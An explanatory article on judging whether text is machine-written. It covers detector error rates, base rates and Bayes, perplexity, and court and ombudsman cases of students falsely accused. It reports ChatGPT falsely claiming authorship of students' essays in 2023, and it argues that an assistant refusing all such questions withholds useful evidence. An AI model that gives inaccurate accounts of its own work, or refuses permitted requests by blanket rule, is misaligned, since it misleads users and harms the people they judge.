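# How an AI assistant should answer when asked whether a text was machine-written

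## What the question asks and how to read an error rate

AI-text detection is the attempt to infer from a finished text whether a person or a language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) wrote it. Teachers, editors and prize juries have wanted such judgments since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and companies such as Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin sell *detectors*, programs built only to estimate whether a text is machine-written. Many people instead paste the text into an *assistant*, a general chat model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and ask whether AI wrote it. For years researchers dismissed this method, with some reason. By November 2026, however, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) had found that the strongest models matched Pangram on English test sets when given only the text and a prompt.

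A capable model can still give a bad answer because the question is vaguer than it looks and people routinely misread error rates, even very low ones.

### Four questions in one

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacking the US Treasury Secretary's interventions in the bond market. The AI detector Pangram scored it as 100% AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." The detector was right, but Paul Gigot, the Journal's editorial page editor, did not treat AI use as decisive. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that Gigot's test was whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument", and that the paper held that Druckenmiller had broken no policy.

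Pangram and Gigot were answering different questions. Pangram estimates who worded a text. Gigot cared who had the ideas, which Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, define as what the author decided to say (the claims, the events, the organisation) apart from the words used to say it. The two can come from different places. Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer scientists write 50 stories from scratch, working only from outlines of machine-generated stories, and Pangram flagged 8% of the results. When models wrote texts from detailed human outlines, Pangram flagged 92%. As answers about wording, these are mostly right. As answers about ideas, they are almost all wrong. (The same researchers' own detector, trained on outlines instead of raw text, scored the ideas in Druckenmiller's op-ed as machine-made too, though they are careful to add that a model's prediction is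 no direct evidence of how anyone wrote anything.)

The amount of editing also matters, and it has no natural cutoff. *Unibuc* (2026), an entry in an academic detection contest, had to sort texts into six classes, including human drafts polished by a machine, machine drafts edited by a human, and "deeply-mixed" texts with no clear seam. Testers disagree about how much machine editing counts. In the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used, any human text that has passed through a language model counts as AI prose, and in one of those benchmarks the lightest edit changes a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. If a chatbot fixed the commas in a student's essay, one tester can therefore call it AI prose and another human prose, even when they agree on every fact about how the student wrote it.

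Whether somebody broke a rule is a separate question, because the rule is not in the text. The Journal's newsroom follows different standards from its editorial page, so different rules would have applied to the same words from a staff reporter. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) separates four claims that an accusation combines: the text resembles machine output, a machine produced it, this person used a machine, and this person broke the rules. Each claim after the first needs evidence that the previous one does not supply. A student can be the real author of an essay and still have used forbidden help, or can have used a permitted grammar tool that left traces throughout the prose. An assistant that has seen only the essay can assess its wording, perhaps its ideas, and roughly the extent of editing, but however good it gets at this, it cannot tell a teacher whether the student cheated.

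### How detectors and assistants reach a verdict

The older kind of detector relies on *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text's words are to a language model. The model reads the text from left to right and assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each word or word fragment) given everything before it. For a text of T words, where p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ that of the second and so on,

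$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1}\times\frac{1}{p_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

If a model gives every word in a text a probability of one in eleven, the text's perplexity is 11. Machine text tends to have low perplexity because language models usually generate words to which language models assign high probability. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) used GPT-2, a small older model, to score human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. The median perplexity was about 44 for the human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. A detector of this kind simply labels a text machine-written if its perplexity falls below a cut-off between those two values.

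*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) refined the idea. It uses a second model to reword small parts of the passage many times, then compares the probability of the original with the average probability of the variants. Machine text tends to become less probable with almost any rewording, while human text shows no such regular drop. The method needs no labelled examples.

Human writing can also have low perplexity. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the example of the Declaration of Independence, which is predictable to models because it was in their training data. Schnell adds technical prose full of standard formulas and the writing of people who use a narrower vocabulary in a second language. The second-language case is one way a detector can have unequal error rates for different groups of writers.

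The newer kind is a *trained classifier*, a neural network that learns the difference from labelled examples. Emi and Spero, who based Pangram's approach on this, started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For a human essay, they asked a language model to write a title and then an essay with that title, which produced a machine text on the same subject. After a first round of training, they ran the classifier on more human documents, collected those it wrongly flagged, generated machine counterparts for them, and trained it again on these hard cases. Nobody specifies which features such a classifier should use, so it can pick up patterns that perplexity misses, but it may do badly on kinds of text, or on new models, that its training did not cover.

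Both kinds of program produce a score and call a text machine-written if the score is above a *threshold*. Someone has to choose the threshold, and its effects can be tested. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) gives the cut-offs for the version of Pangram released in May 2026. A score up to 0.25 means human, 0.75 and above means AI, and there are two grades of assistance between. The paper also reports the share of human texts wrongly flagged in each genre, including 0.02% of nearly 63,000 pieces of English academic writing and 0.49% of nearly 13,000 poems. It describes bullet lists, templated writing and technical manuals as riskier than ordinary prose.

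An assistant instead makes what researchers call a *zero-shot judgment*, meaning that it gets the text and the question but no labelled examples. It gives its verdict in conversation and, unlike most detectors, can explain it. Desai and colleagues used a prompt requesting numbered observations, each with an exact quotation, whether it points to a human or a machine, and how strongly, followed by a numerical estimate of the machine's share. Explanations like these are useful because a reader can go to the quoted sentence and disagree.

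Someone who asks an AI assistant whether a text was machine-written sees no threshold or tested error rate. The answer "This is very likely AI-generated" could come from a model that mislabels one human essay in a thousand or one in five, and the user can't tell which from the wording. The assistant also gives reasons when it is wrong, so having reasons doesn't show that the verdict is right.

### The two rates

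A detector or assistant can make two kinds of error, and each has its own rate. The *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly calls machine-written. The *detection rate* is the share of machine-written texts that it correctly calls machine-written. Neither rate depends on how common machine writing is, because each is calculated from only one of the two groups of texts.

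Researchers usually measure false positives on text old enough that no capable model could have written it, so every flag is a mistake. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses web pages crawled before 2022, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses application essays from before ChatGPT's release. To measure the detection rate, researchers have to generate machine texts themselves, and the result is established only for the models and prompts they used. The admissions study could not measure how many machine-written essays the detectors missed among real applicants, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI.

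With a stricter threshold, a detector falsely flags fewer human writers but misses more machine text. What counts as a flag matters just as much. In the admissions essays, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold once "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use and the required confidence was lowered. A person's chance of being falsely flagged also grows with the number of texts they submit. At a 1% rate per essay, an honest applicant who submits four essays has nearly a 4% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. Because the threshold affects both error rates, testers often compare detectors by fixing the false-positive rate, typically at 1%, and measuring each one's detection rate at that level. Rajendhran and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of about 80,000 documents labelled human fell above it.

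### From a flag to a probability

Someone with a flagged essay wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. The two rates don't provide that probability on their own, because it also depends on the *base rate*, the share of machine-written texts among all the texts someone might ask about.

If a detector with a 90% detection rate checks 1,000 essays, 100 of which are machine-written, it flags 90 of those 100. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human-written essays, so 90 of its 99 flags, or about 91%, are correct. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it flags 90 human-written essays, so only half of its flags are correct.

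Bayes' rule does the same sum in one line. In its odds form,

$$\frac{P(\text{machine}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{human}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{machine})}{P(\text{human})}\times\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{machine})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{human})}$$

or: posterior odds equal prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the text is machine-written than if it is human-written. For a flag it is simply the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. Here the prior odds are 100 to 900, or 1:9. With a 1% false-positive rate the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.01 = 90, and the posterior odds are 90:9, or 10:1. With a 10% rate the ratio is 9 and the posterior odds are 1:1.

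Now vary the base rate and leave the detector alone.

| Machine-written essays per 1,000 | Prior odds | Flags that are right, 1% false-positive rate | Flags that are right, 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1:99 | 48% | 8% |
| 100 | 1:9 | 91% | 50% |
| 500 | 1:1 | 99% | 90% |

In the top row, a detector that wrongly flags only one human essay in a hundred is still wrong about more than half the people it flags. Reading "1% false-positive rate" as "1% chance that this student is innocent" confuses the chance that a human-written essay is flagged with the chance that a flagged essay is human-written. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, and *Phantom Evidence* (2026) pairs it with base-rate neglect.

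If the false-positive rate is low enough, most flags are right even when few texts are machine-written. Masrour and colleagues report a rate of 0.02% for English academic writing. If we still assume a 90% detection rate, the likelihood ratio is 4,500, and about 98% of flags are right when one essay in a hundred is machine-written. For poems, the same detector's false-positive rate is 0.49%, and the share of correct flags drops to 65% at the same base rate. The strength of a flag therefore depends on whether the text resembles those used to measure the published rate, which a user can't tell from the rate alone.

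The base rate is also harder to estimate than the table suggests, because the texts people paste into an assistant are not a random sample. The prior odds that a text was machine-written are lower when a nervous student is checking their own work before handing it in. They are higher when a teacher asks about one essay out of thirty, because the teacher probably has a reason. But if the teacher became suspicious because the prose was smooth and predictable, and the verdict rests on the same smoothness, the teacher has counted one piece of evidence twice.

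The same arithmetic applies when a detector does not flag an essay. In the original example with a 1% false-positive rate, 901 essays go unflagged, and 10 of those are machine-written. Not being flagged therefore lowers the probability that an essay is machine-written from 10% to about 1%, which is good evidence, though not proof, that a person wrote it.

### Why overall accuracy is the wrong number

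Vendors and benchmark papers often quote *accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are correct. In the example of 1,000 essays, the detector with the 10% false-positive rate gets 90 machine essays and 810 human ones right, for an accuracy of 90%. A program that calls every text human also scores 90% without accusing anyone, so the accuracy figure doesn't show that the detector wrongly accused 90 people.

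Someone accused of using AI needs to know how often the judge flags people who wrote their own work (the false-positive rate) and what share of its flags are wrong in a population like theirs. Accuracy combines the false-positive rate with the detection rate, weighted by the mix of human and machine texts in the test set, and it leaves out the share of flags that are wrong. If the test set is mostly machine text, a detector that flags too readily will score misleadingly well. Emi and Spero note that a detector with many false positives can inflate its accuracy just by lowering its threshold. Even when reported separately, the false-positive rate is an average over writers and may not match any one writer's risk.

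### Confidence, and when to withhold a verdict

Detectors and assistants often attach a percentage to the verdict. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. Of all the texts that a well-calibrated judge calls "90% likely AI", nine in ten are machine-written. Schnell asks what "98% AI-generated" on an instructor's screen could mean. The possibilities include a probability, the fraction of sentences that look machine-made, a percentile against some reference collection, or a raw model score rescaled until it looks like a probability, and readers can't tell which from the percent sign.

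A judge can rank texts well and still be badly calibrated. Baidya and colleagues trained a DeBERTa classifier on one collection of questions and answers and tested it on another. Given one machine text and one human text at random, it scored the machine text higher about 88% of the time. But it gave the human answers an average score of 0.85 out of 1, so at the usual cut-off of 0.5 it got only 57% of its verdicts right.

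Even a well-calibrated score is accurate only for a particular base rate. Suppose that a score of 98% was correct in a test collection split evenly between human and machine texts. The odds that a text with that score was machine-written were 49:1, and since the prior odds were 1:1, the likelihood ratio is also 49. With the same likelihood ratio, the score should be 84% in a class where one in ten essays is machine-written, and 33% where one in a hundred is.

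*Abstention* means withholding a verdict because the evidence is too weak for its intended use. Some detectors have a crude version built in. Pangram (2026) set a minimum of 75 words for its 3.1 model, whereas a user can paste two sentences into a chat window and ask an assistant for a verdict. But a word minimum doesn't account for how the verdict will be used. Posterior odds of 1:1 are enough for a teacher to ask a student how the essay came about, but nowhere near enough to fail the student. An assistant that declines every such question on principle is not abstaining in this sense. If its flags carry a likelihood ratio of 90 and the user only wants to know whether to trust a hotel review, declining withholds good evidence and protects hardly anyone.

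## Students accused on the word of ChatGPT or a detector, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Jared Mumm, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce, emailed his animal science class that everyone in it would get an "X", for incomplete. Some of them had walked the stage at graduation that weekend. Mumm explained in the email, which KPEL quoted, that he had pasted each student's last three assignments into ChatGPT "two separate times" and asked whether it had written them. Anyone for whose work ChatGPT answered yes both times got a zero. "I have to gauge what you are learning not a computer," he wrote on one assignment, according to The Washington Post.

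One senior had written her essays in Google Docs, which records timestamps, and took the timestamps to a meeting with Mumm. The person who posted the email on Reddit said three other students had similar records and that Mumm had ignored their emails.

Texas A&M University-Commerce said that nobody failed the class or was barred from graduating, although the story spread under headlines such as Rolling Stone's *Professor Flunks All His Students* (2023). Mumm cleared several students, one admitted using ChatGPT, and several others chose to write a new assignment. A university spokesman told the Post that this last group's diplomas were on hold until they finished it.

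The one admission doesn't vindicate the method. An instructor who accused the whole class without reading a word would have caught the same student.

### What ChatGPT had to go on

ChatGPT had no record of what it had written for other people. In a new conversation the model had the pasted essay, Mumm's question and whatever it had learned in training, and it did what it does with any prompt, which is to produce a plausible reply. When somebody pastes in a fluent essay and asks "did you write this?", "yes" is a plausible reply whoever wrote the essay. (OpenAI later warned teachers against using ChatGPT this way.)

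A model might be able to recognise its own work without a record of having written it. Caiado and Hahsler (2023), in *AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models*, point out that a model generates each word from the words before it, including the user's request. Given both the request and the finished essay, it could in principle check whether it would have produced that essay. But Mumm had only the essays, and a chat window shows text without the probabilities needed for such a check.

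Running every assignment twice helps only against random variation in the answers. If smooth prose produces a false "yes" the first time, it will probably produce one the second time too, so a second answer from the same model about the same text adds very little evidence.

### Two tests from 2023

Researchers soon measured how well chat models could identify machine-written text. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2023) asked models whether a text was "generated by an AI or written by a human", a more neutral question than Mumm's. Their main test set was TuringBench, a public collection of news articles, some by journalists at CNN and The Washington Post and the rest by 19 older language models. GPT-3.5, which they call ChatGPT, judged about 2,000 articles, and the newer GPT-4 judged 500.

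GPT-3.5 tended to call articles human-written, and GPT-4 tended to call them machine-written. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged only about 4% of the journalists' articles, but for most of the 19 generators it recognised fewer than half of the machine-written ones. Bhattacharjee and Liu also gave it 2,000 news articles that it had written itself, and it recognised two. GPT-4 recognised 97% to 100% of the machine-written articles in TuringBench, but it also called more than 95% of the journalists' articles machine-written. Its likelihood ratio on that collection was therefore about 1, which means that a flag from it was no evidence that an article was machine-written. GPT-4 also hardly ever answered that a case was unclear.

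GPT-4 made almost no mistakes on other human writing, which included New York Times articles and film reviews. Bhattacharjee and Liu suspect that the human articles in TuringBench contained stray characters left over from data collection, and that GPT-4 was reacting to those. If they are right, a teacher who copied an essay out of a badly converted PDF could have changed GPT-4's verdict on it.

A multiple-choice prompt with "unsure" as an option made GPT-3.5 perform worse. The model mislabelled texts that it had classified correctly with a simpler prompt, so offering it the chance to abstain did not make it abstain sensibly.

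Caiado and Hahsler's test was smaller and closer to what Mumm did. They had ChatGPT (again GPT-3.5), Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each write 50 essays of about 250 words, and collected 50 human-written passages of similar length from the BBC's website. They then asked each model, in a fresh session, whether a text matched its own writing pattern and choice of words. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

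| Model | Own essays recognised, of 50 | Human texts wrongly claimed, of 50 | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 48 | 4 | 94% | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 45 | 12 | 83% | 3.75 |
| Claude | 2 | 7 | 45% | 0.3 |

ChatGPT's 83% is better than guessing, and it would still have been a terrible basis for grades. In a class where ChatGPT wrote one essay in ten, prior odds of 1:9 and a likelihood ratio of 3.75 leave a 29% chance that a claimed essay is really machine-written. About seven in ten of the accused students would be innocent. Even this may flatter the method, because the human texts were professional news and the machine texts were essays, so a model could do well partly by telling the two genres apart. (Bard was doing more than that, since it recognised only 2 of ChatGPT's 50 essays.)

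The results also changed substantially after each model had paraphrased its own essays. ChatGPT then recognised only 20 of its 50, while the number Claude recognised rose from 2 to 40.

GPT-3.5 recognised 2 of its own 2,000 articles in one study and 45 of its own 50 essays in the other. The studies used different texts and model versions. They also asked different questions, and asking a model whether a text resembles its own writing may well make it more likely to answer yes. A teacher in 2023 could not have known which kind of error a given wording would produce. Desai and colleagues found that the strongest models of 2026 are far better at judging whether a text was machine-written.

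### The Adelphi case

After the incident, officials at Texas A&M University–Commerce said they were working to adopt AI detection tools, and many other institutions did the same. A detector is better at identifying machine-written text than ChatGPT was in 2023, but its score may not be enough to justify disciplining someone. By 2026, courts were hearing disputes about this.

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay. Newby has autism, and a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with the essay. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. Turnitin's detector had scored the essay at 100%, and Oelze also wrote that it did not have the voice he associated with Newby "(or any college student)", according to Newsday. Oelze reported that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a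 writing assistant, but Newby said he had told Oelze that a tutor had helped him with grammar.

Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both put the chance of AI writing at 0%. Adelphi's academic integrity officer found him responsible anyway and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The same officer then rejected his appeal. Newby sued, and on 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record.

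Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, gave several reasons:

- The day after the finding, Oelze had emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and encouraged him to object. Marber held that this undermined the accusation on which everything else rested.
- The university had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, which its own code promised.
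- The integrity officer had "failed to even consider" the two results in Newby's favour.
- The same person had decided both the case and the appeal.

Marber did not decide how accurate Turnitin's detector is or whether Newby had used AI, and New York law didn't require her to. A court reviewing a private university's discipline considers whether the university acted arbitrarily and whether it substantially followed its own rules. Her ruling does not bind other judges, because New York's Supreme Court, where she sits, is a trial court. Some of her reasoning is also debatable. In the parts of Oelze's email that she quotes, he complains about the procedure but does not say he has changed his mind about the essay.

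The two clean results were not strong evidence of innocence either. In Caiado and Hahsler's test the year before, ZeroGPT had cleared 34 of the 50 human texts, but also 18 of ChatGPT's 50 essays. At those rates, a clean result only about halves the odds that ChatGPT wrote a text. A family can also keep trying detectors until one gives the result they want. Still, an officer who relies on one detector and ignores two others needs a reason to trust the first, and Adelphi's officer gave none in the decisions Marber describes.

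### Drafts, transcripts and references

In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's appeals can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). In July 2025 it published several summaries of AI cases, which give more detail than Marber did about what a university should look at.

One case in OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) concerns an international student whose assignment Turnitin had flagged. The university called the student to a viva, an oral examination about the work, and its misconduct panel later recorded that the student had admitted to using AI to translate and paraphrase. But the ombudsman read the transcript and found that the student had said they used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The panel had not looked at notes or drafts, although the university's procedure called for them,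 and had not considered whether the detector might be less reliable for this student.

But the ombudsman upheld only part of the complaint. The finding of collusion stood because another person had helped with the assignment more than the proofreading policy allowed, though nobody had shown that the work broke the rule about AI.

In another OIA summary, an autistic student received a zero after a panel compared the flagged essay with the student's earlier work. Such comparisons can be good evidence, but the university hadn't shared all the material, so the student could not explain the differences. The panel also hadn't properly weighed the student's planning notes. The same software had already flagged another of the student's essays, which the university had accepted as the student's own. After the ombudsman upheld the complaint, the university reconsidered and found no misconduct.

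Vivas also have problems. In a third OIA case, the student argued that they had forgotten parts of the work because so much time had passed since submission. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the ombudsman thought the university had relied too heavily on the viva.

Invented references seem to be stronger evidence than the word of ChatGPT or a detector, because language models are known for producing them and anyone can check whether a source exists, but someone has to do the checking. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes a marketing student at the University of Groningen whose reference list contained errors that ChatGPT had introduced. He said that he had only asked it to reorganise the list, and produced an earlier version without the errors. The examination board still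 found fraud, because the thesis itself cited three sources that were missing from the list, and the board believed these were also invented. The judge at the Dutch Council of State searched for the three sources on a computer, found a match for each, and cleared the student of fraud.

Students also lose these cases. The Council of State was less lenient with two others that summer. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, October 2026) reports that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references. The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, after faculty members said that his exam answers showed signs of AI use. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that a state appeals court found substantial evidence for the decision. A federal judge had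 already dismissed a separate suit by Yang. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. By contrast, Adelphi did not give Newby the adviser or the independent appeal that its own rules promised.

### Who has to prove it

Under OIA's *Casework note*, the university must prove the accusation, and the student does not have to disprove it. The standard of proof is the balance of probability, meaning more likely than not. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* states the same rule for the university's own investigations.

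A detector's flag may not meet this standard on its own, even if the detector's published false-positive rate is low. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 91% of flags were right at a 1% false-positive rate, which is well past "more likely than not". But a published rate may not hold for a particular student, and the autistic student whom the same software flagged twice had reason to doubt that it did. Even a correct flag does not show that the student broke a rule. The ombudsman therefore wants decision-makers to weigh a detector's report against other evidence and to ask students for drafts and notes.

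In practice, accused students often have to prove that they didn't use AI. In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (2025), an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC, Bergin reports seeing emails in which integrity officers at Australian Catholic University asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories. One paramedic student sent dozens of pages of evidence, but when he asked to see the university's evidence, he received a copy of his own essay.

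The number of cases there was large, though the exact figure is disputed. Internal documents showed nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called those figures "substantially overstated" and said it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. It also said it immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin's AI detector alone, but the documents Bergin obtained indicate that it regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The university dropped the detector in March 2025. The share of referrals dismissed is not a false-positive rate, because some dismissed students may have used AI and some of the others may have been innocent but unable to show it.

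If an accused student's document history shows hours of false starts, it is good evidence of human work, because few people would fake one. The lack of a history proves much less, since plenty of honest students throw away their notes or write in a program that doesn't keep a history. If universities treat missing drafts as a sign of guilt, they punish students for not saving evidence before they were accused.

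### What an accusation costs

Newby's formal penalty was a workshop, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. His family spent a six-figure sum on lawyers to remove the first finding, which few families could afford to do.

A student can also suffer most of the harm before the verdict. Australian Catholic University took six months to clear a nursing student whom Bergin calls Madeleine. During that time, her transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs, and she believes this is partly why she did not get one. Suing can also publicly link a student's name to the accusation. According to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), a University of Michigan student who sued over discipline for AI use could not do so anonymously.

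There is little systematic evidence on how much distress accusations cause. *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (Curtis and White, 2026) reports a survey of 771 students at two Australian universities, 22 of whom said they had been investigated for misconduct. More than half of the 22 reported extremely severe anxiety during the process, at a level found in the top 2% of the general population. Only three scored in the normal range for depression, anxiety and stress. The sample is tiny, the students were recalling past events, and the investigations covered every kind of misconduct and included both guilty and innocent students. Still, the results suggest that an investigation is itself a punishment, so a false flag may harm a student even if the panel eventually clears them.

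### The teachers' side

The record of appeals and lawsuits is one-sided because students can complain when a university falsely accuses them, but nobody files a complaint about a classmate who got away with cheating. The OIA notes that it cannot tell from its data how much AI use goes undetected.

AI use in schoolwork is probably common. Turnitin reported AI use in more than half of the Australian university assignments it analysed, and in 10% of them more than 80% of the content was AI-written, according to UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026). UTS points out that a high score can reflect use that the student disclosed. For American schools, Altavena (2026), in *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help*, cites a survey in which 70% of teenagers said they used AI for schoolwork, which also includes permitted use. She describes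 Paige Wyatt, an English teacher who spent her own money on detection tools because her students cheated so often, some by copying Google's AI summaries. At least 13 states have passed laws on AI in education, but Altavena found that state guidance rarely gives teachers concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating.

If teachers do nothing, students who write their own essays are at a disadvantage. They spend hours on their work, compete for grades with students whose essays took a minute, and know that this is happening. Teachers are harmed too, because they spend evenings commenting on prose that nobody wrote in order to learn anything.

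Some teachers can now test a detector on their own students' work. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a professor describes running Pangram on short responses from past classes. It flagged none of the 278 written before ChatGPT's release, though with a sample that size the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. It flagged 21 of 50 responses from autumn 2025 as AI or mixed, and a 1% error rate would account for less than one of those. This is much better evidence than a vendor's overall accuracy figure, because the old texts came from the same kind of students doing the same kind of work. But it doesn't show how much help each student had, and most teachers don't have years of old coursework to test.

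In December 2025 Mike Perkins, who researches academic integrity, told NPR (2025) that detectors were "not fit for purpose". American school districts were spending thousands of dollars on them at the time. Perkins had tested Turnitin, GPTZero and Copyleaks, so his results and the professor's do not contradict each other. Together, they mean that a general claim that detectors work or don't work is too crude to guide a school.

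The accusations continued into autumn 2026. In October, Wallace (2026) reported in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a University of Houston-Downtown senior who had received an F over supposedly AI-generated assignments had won an appeal. Prothero (2026) covered a new report on how AI fuels mistrust in schools in *How AI Suspicions Are Undermining Student-Teacher Relationships*.

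Some teachers no longer rely only on the finished text and also look at how it was written. In *These teachers fight AI cheating*, Tiku (2026) reports that the director of the University of Baltimore's writing program recommended an app that tracks students' activity as they write. The app adds surveillance, and a determined cheat can still retype a chatbot's essay by hand, but it gives honest students a record of their work. Editors can rarely watch a stranger write. In *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, Johnston (2026) reported at the end of October that they too are turning to detectors, and that writers who say they did not use AI are left guessing what triggered the flag.

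## Ninety-one essays by Chinese students: false positives on non-native English

The ombudsman for English and Welsh universities faulted a misconduct panel for not asking whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for an international student. People who share that worry usually cite one small experiment from early 2023, reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test that many foreign university applicants take, and compared the results with those for 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14.

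On average, the detectors classified 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with 5% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, about a fifth of the total, and only two of the 91 passed every detector.

For these writers, a flag was almost no evidence of machine writing. Even if a detector caught every machine-written essay, the likelihood ratio of its flag would be 1/0.61, or about 1.6. In a class where one essay in ten is machine-written, 85% of the flags would be wrong. The same calculation for the American eighth-graders gives a likelihood ratio of 19, with about a third of the flags wrong.

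### How a small vocabulary lowers perplexity

Liang and colleagues attributed the false positives to perplexity. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Education Week in 2023 that people still learning English may rely on more common words. A language model assigns a high probability to a common word in a familiar phrase, which lowers the text's perplexity.

A small shift in vocabulary can greatly change a text's perplexity. Suppose a text has only two kinds of word, predictable ones with a probability of 1/4 and unusual ones with a probability of 1/400. If half the words are predictable, its perplexity is 40. If three quarters are predictable, it is about 13. Baidya and colleagues measured median perplexities of about 44 for human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's, so changing a quarter of the words would move this text from near the human median to near ChatGPT's.

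The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged did have significantly lower perplexity than the rest. To test the explanation further, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. When they asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

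The first of these results is much stronger evidence than the second. ChatGPT had reworded the American essays, so some of the new flags may have been correct responses to ChatGPT's prose and had nothing to do with simple words. But ChatGPT had reworded the TOEFL essays too, which should have attracted more flags, and the number fell by four fifths. (Strictly speaking, the remaining 12% are no longer false positives.)

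Elaborate wording also made machine-written text harder to detect. The detectors flagged all 31 college application essays that ChatGPT had written, but only 13% after ChatGPT rewrote them in "literary language".

### What 91 essays can and cannot show

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, but its size is unlikely to explain the 56-point gap between the groups. With 91 essays, chance alone could move a rate of 61% by about ten points either way.

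The choice of groups is a bigger problem. One set of essays came from people preparing for or taking an English exam, and the other came from American schoolchildren. The writers therefore differed in age, task and probably polish as well as in first language. Young teenagers misspell words and wander off the subject, which tends to raise perplexity. Detectors might also have flagged many formal exam essays by native-speaking adults, but the study had no such group. All the TOEFL essays came from one forum, and essays posted online may not be typical of learners' writing.

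Liang and colleagues also looked for this pattern in the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores. This supports the first half of the explanation in a very different kind of writing, though the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.035) and a country is a rough guide to an author's first language.

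The detectors are the most outdated part of the study. Most relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and Liang and colleagues warned that detectors built on newer models might behave differently.

### The same essays, tested again

*Different Time, Different Language* (2026), a study mainly about Czech, includes a rerun of the English experiment with a current commercial detector, Plagramme. Plagramme flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%), compared with an average of 61% for the seven detectors tested in 2023 and 48% for the best of them. But the gap between the TOEFL and American essays was also 23 points, which implies that Plagramme flagged none of the American essays.

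Perplexity doesn't explain the remaining gap. Plagramme's scores barely correlated with how predictable the texts were, so it must have picked up something else that the TOEFL essays share. *Different Time, Different Language* found that Czech texts by non-native writers didn't have lower perplexity than those by native writers, and that three families of detector showed no systematic bias against non-native writers.

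Other vendors report that they have closed the gap. According to the admissions website GradPilot, Pangram retested the TOEFL essays in April 2025 and flagged none of them, and only about 0.03% of the texts in four collections of learner English. Copyleaks' *AI Detector Accuracy for Non-Native English Content* gives a false-positive rate below 1%. After the 2023 study, Turnitin said it had found a significant difference only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. All three companies were testing their own products. Flagging none of the 91 essays is also compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and because the essays have been public since 2023, any vendor could have used them to improve its detector. Pangram's result on the four larger collections is more informative, and an outside team should repeat that test.

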